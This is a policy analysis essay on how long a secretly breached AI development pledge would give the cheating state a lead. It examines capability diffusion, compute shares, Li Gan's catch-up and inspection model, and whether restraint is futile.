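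OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model allows a longer comparison. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents the model's proof that solutions to the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem. That day Alpöge also published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

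According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, and two organisations independently reviewed its computer code and were confident that it was correct. So Anthropic had a model that could help produce work of similar importance within ten and a half weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This doesn't show that the two models were equal, because they had worked on different problems and Alpöge had steered the research. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* adds that his announcement didn't identify the version of Claude.

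Anthropic was also close before OpenAI announced anything. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, describes an unreleased version of Claude that failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. If the hypothesis is true, certain points called zeros must all lie on one line, and Claude raised the share proven to lie on it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

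The two companies had learned from each other's results without using each other's models. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set its model to work on the prize problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him the Navier–Stokes problem "was going to fall". A rumour was enough to make OpenAI redirect a great deal of compute, but a state that kept its pledge and heard no such rumour would have no reason to do the same.

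OpenAI has since released much more information than a cheater would. In October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many more results, with ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate that the average result took as much compute as three hours of work by the company's ChatGPT Pro service. Rivals could study the proofs and perhaps train on them. OpenAI has been less open about a later claim. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Rivals can't tell whether the result is correct, so they learn less from it than from the published Navier–Stokes proof.

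Outsiders also misjudged what unreleased models could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Even Anthropic had written in August that it did not expect the techniques behind its partial result to lead to a full proof. A state that kept its pledge could be just as wrong if it guessed a hidden model's abilities from those of public models.

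These cases probably make catching up look easier than it would be after a secret breach. Both companies had announced their models' achievements, and both had large supplies of advanced chips. They were also competing for customers and prestige, while a state that kept the pledge would have been holding back. Still, the cases show that a rival close to the same level can sometimes match a withheld model quickly without distilling it, but a state that kept the pledge would be that close only if it had continued its research in the meantime.

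### Why better methods help the richer side more

Suppose the complier discovers the breach and learns all the cheater's methods. If the cheater has more compute, it can still get more out of those methods than the complier can. Pilz and colleagues describe the relationship with a simple model, in which a developer that spends an amount i on compute gets performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of computing operations that a given sum of money buys. It increases as chips improve. The function f_a gives the performance that a developer can get from those operations, and it increases as training methods improve. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given sum buys, which they call the performance effect.

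The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the American company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. By then OpenAI was working on GPT-4, a far more capable model that reportedly cost up to $100 million to train.

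In an invented example that shows both effects, a cheater has eight times the complier's compute, and both have the same methods. Improvements to those methods double the value of each side's compute every year, and a model's error falls by a fifth whenever this "effective" compute grows eightfold.

| Year | Complier's effective compute | Cheater's effective compute | Complier's error | Cheater's error | Difference in error |
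|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 512 | 64 | 51 | 13 |

The complier reaches the cheater's starting level in year 3, but by then the cheater has improved further. The complier stays three years behind for as long as this continues, although the difference in error between them shrinks.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) gives more weight to that shrinking difference. In its brief on "meek" models, which developers train with modest resources, it argues that each additional dollar of compute buys less improvement, so these models will gradually approach the best ones. Pilz and colleagues accept that followers can catch up where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little room to improve.

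Both arguments can be right, because some uses stop benefiting much from better models, while others are contests. A company that wants its invoices read correctly gains little from a slightly better model once nearly every invoice comes out right. In trading or a lawsuit, which Pilz and colleagues give as examples, a slight advantage can decide the result. Hacking a defended network and fighting a war are also contests. Since a cheating state would want its hidden model mainly for such contests, the convergence of meek models would help a state that keeps the pledge less than it helps an ordinary business.

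Pilz and colleagues first assume in their model that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, then discuss what happens when the leaders keep theirs private. In a secret breach, the cheater would have its own improvements first. A pledge that limits training would also cap the complier's performance but not the cheater's.

### Whose chips

Secrecy would help any country that cheated, but greater computing power would help only the country that has it. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected these shares to change little through 2027. If the United States cheated, other countries would therefore find it hard to catch up even after its methods leaked. If China cheated and its methods leaked, the United States could use them in a larger training run than China could.

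China could reduce this disadvantage by putting more of its chips into one programme. Companies in both countries divide their chips among many projects and products. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's supply, and that DeepSeek had barely 1%. In its scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its chips into a national project, which then has 10% of the world's supply, against 15% to 20% for the leading American project. But it would be hard to hide a programme that took so many chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and their customers. A smaller programme would be easier to hide but would gain a smaller lead.

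### Running many copies

Heim and Pilz point out that a developer with a larger compute budget can run more copies of a model, or run them faster. Two countries with the same model weights could therefore get very different amounts of work from them. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the United States could run five copies for every one China could run, if both used the same proportion of their chips and the chips were equally good.

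OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows what many copies of a model can do. Business Today, citing The Guardian, reports that the effort involved 10,000 AI systems and $15 million. A thief who stole the same weights but had only a few hundred chips could have given the model the same problem, but it would have made far fewer attempts to solve it.

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

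P = 1 − (1 − s)^n

Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts at the simulated network attack. At that rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97%. A real attacker would gain less from extra attempts, because a failed one might alert the defenders and the same obstacle might stop every copy. But an attacker with more chips could also attack more targets at once.

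This advantage can also help the state that keeps its pledge. If the United States stole the weights of a hidden Chinese model, it could probably run more copies of the model than the programme that built it could.

### Copying a weapon and copying a model

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that military technology has become harder to copy even though information travels more easily. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's new Dreadnought and challenged British superiority. A century later, China was struggling to build fighter aircraft as good as America's. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons, which has made the barriers to entry so high that imitation no longer saves time or money.

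Much of the difficulty comes at the end of a project. Engineers on the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the total cost, according to an article in The Washington Post. The article also describes China's trouble with jet engines, in which parts a tenth of a millimetre out can cause problems. The same writers explain in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that very small flaws can make a whole weapon fail or leave an aircraft open to enemy countermeasures. China may have solved some of these problems since 2019, but they had already delayed it by years.

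Model weights don't present this problem, since a digital copy is exact. Gilli and Gilli's argument does apply to the machines that make advanced chips, and to the sensors, weapons and communications that a military would connect to a model. A cheater that spends a year connecting its hidden model to its air defences will find and fix many faults that appear only when the whole system runs. A complier that steals the weights gets none of those repairs, and many of them would not work with its own radars and missiles.

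How much this matters depends on how often a system can fail and still be useful. A hacking model that fails seven times in ten is still useful, so stolen weights would give the complier much of the cheater's ability once it had the chips to run them. Air defence may get only one chance against an incoming missile, so the complier would have to do far more work before it could rely on a stolen model for that. The cheater would also have trouble making its model reliable enough, because realistic tests of air defences involve many people, any of whom could reveal the programme.

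## How long a hidden lead would last: a worked model

A secret programme closes most of the routes by which AI capability spreads, but a government can't work out from that alone how many months a hidden lead would last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, gives a method for calculating it. Gan chose his numbers to illustrate a scenario that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the scenario ends 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

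### Why a six-month lag can take twelve months to close

The follower in Gan's model improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. If G is the gap between them,

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion includes training on the leader's model outputs, reading published papers, hiring engineers and stealing files. It slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn.

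If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. Starting from G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

It reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Gan calls T* the catch-up time, and it can be much longer than the lag. For example, suppose a follower is six months behind, measured in months of the leader's normal progress, and has been keeping pace, so that it gains one month of progress every month. If its own research supplies 0.2 of that month and diffusion supplies the other 0.8, then δ is 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.133, and T* is ln(5) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months.

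| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap (months of progress) | Follower's speed (months of progress per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first half-year and needs another half-year for the rest. Its progress slows because the leader has stopped producing new things to copy, so the follower gradually runs out of them and has to rely on its own research, which is only a fifth as fast.

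The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan took a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time as given and solved for the values of a and δ that produce both. His own contribution is to work out what follows from those two judgements, above all how the catch-up time changes during a long pause.

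In his full model, the follower's research also speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better models to help with the work. The fitted δ is then 0.106, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. With those values, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 15 to 16 months. The full model gives 12 months because it includes the acceleration.

### When the follower cheats

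Suppose both countries halt and the follower secretly starts again. Diffusion now helps the cheater, because the follower can still copy the leader's existing models and methods.

The catch-up time is 12 months if the follower cheats on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. The gap between the two countries is the same in all three cases, but the catch-up time falls because both keep buying chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Each year of the pause therefore doubles how fast the follower could do its own research if it broke the pledge. Tests of the two countries' public models would show no change.

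The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own development. As this window shrinks, a fixed standard for inspections can become too weak. Inspectors who always find a secret programme within ten months would be quick enough on the first day of the pause, when the window is twelve months, but a year later they could be more than a month too late.

Gan assumes the follower cheats with its whole national programme, which would be hard to hide. A smaller programme would be slower because algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not, as a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* points out. In the example with round numbers, a hidden programme with a quarter of the follower's compute would do its own research half as fast and catch up in 16.5 months instead of 12.

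### How much inspection would deter it

Gan next asks whether both countries would pay for enough inspection to make cheating unattractive. He scores the outcomes for each country:

- 3.2 if it advances and its rival doesn't respond in time
- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances

These scores combine the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, the value of controlling what comes afterwards, and the cost of development. Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he put on survival and control.

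Suppose inspectors find secret programmes at an average rate of m per month. The chance that they find one within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and the cheater's score drops to 1.0. Keeping the pledge is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which works out as m ≥ 0.383 / w. Halving the window therefore doubles the inspection needed to deter a cheater.

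Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m points, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing. The inspection rate, m, therefore can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Score for pausing, after inspection costs |
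|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

With no delay in restarting, the window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the inspection needed to deter the follower would leave both countries worse off than racing, which scores 1.0.

The inspection that Gan requires is light. At the start of the pause, it would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. It would catch a cheater within the window only 32% of the time, leaving a follower that cheated a 68% chance of success. It still deters cheating because a cheater that is caught loses a lot. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much inspection, which is over three times the most that either country would pay for.

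The 18.9-month limit also depends heavily on the inputs. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if the countries also do equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, because this makes pausing less risky and so more valuable.

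A slow response also shortens how long the agreement can last. A one-month delay in restarting brings the limit forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing from an AI agreement, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If the leader had to wait that long after finding a breach, Gan's agreement would last only until about month 4.

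The leader must also be willing to restart. It is willing under the scores Gan chose, which value racing at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. But his scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, and at that level of risk the leader would rather keep waiting even after it discovers the breach. No amount of inspection deters a follower that expects this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

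A follower that overtakes the leader may not stay ahead. If it cheats from the first day while the leader observes a 36-month pause, the follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader still reaches the end of the scenario first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. Cheating therefore gives it a temporary lead, which is worth having only if it can use that lead before the leader catches up.

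Diffusion helps this cheater catch up, so less diffusion gives the leader more time. Halving δ lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it by 1.5 months.

### When the leader cheats

If the leader cheats, diffusion helps the complier, because it can copy the leader's advances. Gan assumes how long the complier would have to respond rather than deriving it. His main example uses a window of 12 months. In a variant, the window shrinks as compute grows, which moves the limit on the agreement from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

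The rest of this calculation takes only its δ of 0.106 from Gan. Two countries start at the limit set by their pledge. One secretly resumes development and gains one month of progress every month, while the other stays at the limit. After D months, the second country discovers the breach, leaves the pledge and resumes development at the same speed.

Diffusion does nothing for the complier during the hidden months, because the pledge stops it from using anything it learns to train a better model. The lead therefore grows from zero to D months. After the discovery both countries advance equally fast through their own research, so only diffusion closes the gap:

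lead t months after discovery = D × e^(−δt)

The lead halves every ln(2) ÷ 0.106 = 6.5 months. A cheater that went undetected for a year would still be about six months ahead half a year after its discovery, and about three months ahead a year after it.

To compare breaches of different lengths, it helps to add up the lead over time in lead-months. One lead-month is a lead of one month that lasts for a month, so a six-month lead that lasts for two months counts as twelve. The total is

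exposure = D²/2 + D/δ

The first part builds up before the discovery and the second part after it.

| Months undetected | Lead-months before discovery | Lead-months after discovery | Total | Total if δ is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 61 |
| 6 | 18 | 57 | 75 | 131 |
| 12 | 72 | 113 | 185 | 298 |
| 24 | 288 | 226 | 514 | 741 |

Diffusion appears only in the second part of the formula, so it speeds up the complier's recovery more than it prevents the lead. If the complier could steal the hidden model's weights on the day it discovered a year-long breach, and had the chips to run them, its exposure would stop growing at 72 lead-months. Without diffusion, the twelve-month gap would never close.

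For any breach shorter than about 19 months, most of the exposure comes after discovery. Discovering the breach after six months instead of twelve still cuts total exposure from 185 to 75, but a complier that finds out quickly may be behind for a long time afterwards.

A small lead that lasts a long time can add up to as many lead-months as a large one that ends quickly, but the two may not be equally useful to a cheater. Suppose the cheater needs a lead of at least six months to break into the complier's military networks. If the complier takes a year to find out, the cheater has such a lead for 12.5 months, from the middle of the hidden year until 6.5 months after the discovery. If δ is half as large, it has such a lead for 19 months. If the complier finds out after six months, the cheater's lead starts to shrink as soon as it reaches six months.

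These results also hold if one country starts ahead. In the example with round numbers, the follower normally stays six months behind, the gap at which diffusion makes up for its slower research. If the leader cheats for a year, it ends up 18 months ahead. Once the cheating is discovered, the gap shrinks back towards six months, and the extra twelve months disappear at the same rate as between two equal countries.

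#### A cheater that is faster, or that stops

The cheater may also be faster than the complier after the discovery, perhaps because it uses the hidden model for research. If it advances at twice the complier's own speed, it adds a month of lead every month while diffusion removes 10.6% of the gap. The two balance when

1 = δG, so G = 1 ÷ 0.106 ≈ 9.4 months

The lead then never disappears. If the complier had found out after six months, the lead would even grow, from six months towards 9.4.

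More chips alone could make an American cheater that fast. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had a fivefold advantage in chips over China. Under Gan's assumption about how compute affects research speed, American research would then run about 2.2 times as fast as Chinese research.

If China were the cheater, the same advantage would help the complier. Suppose a hidden programme used all of China's research capacity for a year. After its discovery, the United States would erase the lead in under seven months with diffusion and in about ten months without it. Diffusion therefore matters most to a complier with less compute than the cheater, because its own research can't close the gap.

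A cheater that stops when the complier finds out loses its lead much faster. A complier starting twelve months behind could then catch up in 7.7 months, or in twelve months if it relied only on its own research.

#### How long the breach stays hidden

A breach may go undetected for longer than six or twelve months. In Gan's model, inspectors take 18 months on average to find a secret programme, even at the highest inspection rate that both countries would pay for. A breach of that length produces about 332 lead-months. A defector or a careless email could reveal the programme sooner, but a complying state can't count on either.

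The formula also measures the lead in months of progress, and a month of progress adds more capability late in a pause than early on. Gan calculates that, between two equal countries, a secret programme that starts a year into the pause covers in about 7 months what would have taken it 12 at the beginning, and one that starts after two years needs less than 4. The complier's research would also be faster, so it might not take longer to catch up, but the cheater could do more with its lead in the meantime.

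### How reliable the diffusion rate is

Nobody has measured δ. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's two judgements, and the project gives no derivation for either. The project explains its estimate of a year by saying that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project, took the same view in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, arguing that slowing the United States would slow China too. Because he belongs to the same group, his view gives the estimate no independent support.

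Researchers have measured the lag between public models. The one-year figure is harder to check, because no leading country has halted its AI development long enough to show how quickly a follower would catch up. If we keep that figure fixed and vary only the lag within the project's range, Gan's simple formula gives very different values of δ. The last column applies these values to a leader that cheats for a year.

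| Lag before the halt | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | δ | Lead-months from a year's cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 0.235 | 123 |
| 6 months | 80% | 0.133 | 162 |
| 8 months | 58% | 0.073 | 236 |

The measured lags most relevant to a secret breach are six to eight months. They fit the lower two rows better, where capabilities spread more slowly and a hidden lead lasts longer.

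Gan's fitted numbers also imply that China's own research is implausibly slow. Diffusion can supply 81% of the follower's progress only if the follower's own research is as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, but China has closer to 20% of America's. Chinese developers might get less out of each chip, or use more of their chips to serve customers, but these handicaps would have to be very large to explain the gap.

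In one of Gan's alternative cases, the follower does its own research at 42% of the leader's speed, about the speed he assumes a fifth of the compute would allow. Diffusion supplies 41% of its progress, and δ is half as large as in the main example. The follower would need 7.6 months to catch a leader that had stopped, and the agreement would last until month 2.5 instead of month 18.9. This case fits the chip estimates much better, so 12 months probably overstates how long a leader that keeps its word would stay ahead.

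That result differs from the earlier one, in which halving δ gave the leader an extra 2.9 months, because the follower's own research differs between the two cases. If a government blocks half of the diffusion and the follower's research stays the same, the follower slows down. But if diffusion was always half as strong as Gan assumed, the follower must have been doing more of the work itself to keep pace, and it can continue that work after the leader stops.

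If the leader cheats for a year, the smaller δ raises the resulting exposure from 185 to about 298 lead-months. Correcting the estimate therefore makes cheating more attractive to both countries. A cheating follower catches up sooner because it depends less on copying. Less of a cheating leader's work spreads, so its lead lasts longer.

The true δ after a breach by the leader could be lower still. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast China learns from American companies that sell their best models, but a cheater can keep its hidden model off the market even after the complier finds out. It might also restrict its engineers' travel and stop its laboratories from publishing. If those measures cut δ to a quarter of Gan's value, a year of cheating would produce about 525 lead-months, and the lead would take more than two years to halve. The estimate also covers only China learning from the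 United States, and nobody has made a similar one for the United States learning from a secret Chinese programme.

A fixed δ also implies that a lead always fades at the same rate, but in RAND's economic model a lead can reinforce itself. Once the breach is public, a cheater no longer has to hide its AI model, so it could sell access and spend the income on chips. The gap might then shrink more slowly than 10.6% a month, or start to grow again.

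## Whether copying makes the complier's restraint pointless

The spread of AI capabilities helps a complier recover after a breach, but it also casts doubt on whether the pledge is worthwhile. If other developers will soon have a dangerous capability anyway, a state that holds back may give up money and influence without preventing anything. Most people who argue this are Americans opposed to slowing AI development, though a Chinese government could reason the same way.

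### The case against holding back

Suppose a government has promised not to let its developers build a model that finds ways into power grid control systems, although they could. The developers lose sales, and foreign customers get used to a competitor's models. Within a year, a rival state has such a model, or a developer in a third country publishes the weights of one. The government must then defend its grid against the model anyway, and its own engineers have never worked with anything as capable.

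Falling costs strengthen this argument. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for the largest training runs, but not for repeating an old result cheaply. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi,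 Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling what developers build, and how it spreads, becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

American politicians usually make a different argument, that a slower United States would fall behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, who estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". Arbel and Tokson collect more examples. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that doesn't fully share human aims. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that a country behind in AI would fall behind everywhere. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September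 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Some writers also doubt that China would slow down if asked. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The article observes that a country this close behind rarely agrees to slow down.

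The clearest statement that restraint is futile comes from Liu Shengyu, a Chinese engineer who writes low-level chip software at DeepSeek and expects AI to match him at it within a year. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. His argument holds even if no company overtakes another.

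Copying supports Liu's argument much better than the politicians', because a rival that only copies can hardly overtake a state that is holding back. mtslive's *America First* notes that the same people sometimes say both that China steals its progress and that it will race ahead if America slows, but the first claim weakens the second.

### The water-skier

The Economist reports, in an October 2026 article republished by Hindustan Times, that some experts compare China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. A skier may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. China might speed up if America did, but its developers would also slow down if America slowed. The article concludes that China might not overtake "even a slowing towboat", which would make it easier for Washington to regulate AI.

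The water-skier comparison leaves out the research that Chinese laboratories do themselves. The Economist calls much of China's progress homegrown and notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. That figure reflects Chinese education more than Chinese companies, because many of these researchers work in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. But DeepSeek had published the training method behind R1 months before OpenAI showed o1-preview, so Chinese laboratories can clearly find important methods on their own.

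ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead compares distillation to cycling close behind another rider, which saves energy by reducing wind resistance. The following rider can still ride alone, only more slowly. The article cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. By this estimate, distillation halves that lead to about 6.5 months. This is close to Saif Khan's view that the gap could almost double without distillation.

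The ChinaTalk author thinks followers save even more than this. American laboratories pay high prices for the newest training data and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell to others for far less a few months later. The author also doubts that Chinese laboratories make up the difference by finding more efficient methods, since laboratories with more chips can run more experiments.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much lead a state would lose by slowing down alone. If a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. If the United States alone halved the compute its developers could use, its lead would drop from 6.5 months to about 3, or to about 5 if China's gains from copying shrank in proportion to the lead. Cutting compute to a quarter would eliminate the lead, or halve it if China's gains from copying shrank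 in this way. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute would cut a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it.

Gan's equation for the follower's speed, a + δG, shows how slow the boat can go before the skier passes it. If the leader slows to a speed r instead of stopping, the gap G settles where the two speeds are equal:

G = (r − a) / δ

The follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader's speed, r, is higher than the speed of the follower's own research, a. In the example with a six-month gap (a = 0.2 and a diffusion rate δ of 0.133), a leader that halves its speed keeps a lead of a little over two months. In the example with an eight-month gap (a = 0.42, δ = 0.073), the lead shrinks to about one month.

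In both cases, the lead would eventually end if, as Gan assumes, the follower's research doubles in speed each year. The follower's own research would pass half the leader's normal speed after about 16 months in the first case and three months in the second. From then on, the follower would gain on the leader and eventually overtake it.

The water-skier comparison holds for a modest slowdown that lasts months. It might hold for a year or more if China depends on copying as heavily as Gan's main example assumes, but it probably doesn't. A leading state that plans to stop advancing for several years while its rival continues can take little reassurance from the comparison.

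Copying also does not help a follower that keeps a pledge when the leader breaks it. If China held back and the United States did not, American developers would continue at the same speed and China would fall further behind. Chinese restraint would mainly affect third parties. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, people everywhere would wait longer for a strong model they could download and modify.

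### How much slowing Amodei thinks the lead allows

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts part of the futility argument. He wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he doesn't want them to stop training. He proposes three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each leading company.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
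- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

The second step has a limit. Qian quotes Amodei, who writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China, because projects linked to the Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. If China keeps the same speed whatever America does, a seven-month American lead would allow seven months of delay before China draws level, whether America stops at once or slows gradually.

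Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make AI safer. A lead of six to nine months doesn't give them that much time unless China slows down too or the lead grows. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asks Washington to refuse China advanced chips, stop chip smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that the lead is "as large as possible".

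Qian asked people in Washington who favoured a bigger lead before slowing down how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she suspects the real answer is always "larger". She thinks the fear behind that answer comes from beliefs about China's talent, electricity and data, which matter less to frontier AI than chips do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in and for how long.

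Widening the lead may also make a pledge harder to get. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai said, according to an article on NDTV, that China would want Washington to remove export controls if it sought cooperation on AI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader sometimes pauses while the follower sprints. The follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, but cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that Amodei's plan needs Beijing to share his fears.

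In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full stop. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks a slower pace is worth having. He therefore holds that restraint becomes self-defeating beyond a certain amount, and that a country can increase how much restraint it can exercise before that happens.

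### What defenders can do with a delay

Even if a capability will eventually spread, delaying it can give defenders time to prepare. Toner calls the lag between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't yet do it.

Toner distinguishes two aims that governments often confuse. The first is to track or limit the most advanced systems at any moment, which always need large numbers of chips. The second is to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from everybody who might misuse it. She thinks the second aim is hopeless in the long run, but she would accept measures that delay the spread by a year or two, as long as governments use that time to prepare.

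She suggests preparing for cyberattacks by training the operators of power, water and similar systems, using the best models to build defensive software before attackers have equally good ones, and planning how an economy would recover from a large attack. She suggests preparing for engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks and developing medicines that work against many germs. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

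Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long a buffer can be. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on its hacking ability in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, predicted that China would have an equal model before the end of the year. In December 80,000 Hours still expected one within months. So defenders have had about eight months in which nobody could download such a model from a Chinese developer. But by the end of April OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, which did equally well on the institute's simulated attack, so defenders had hardly any buffer against anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

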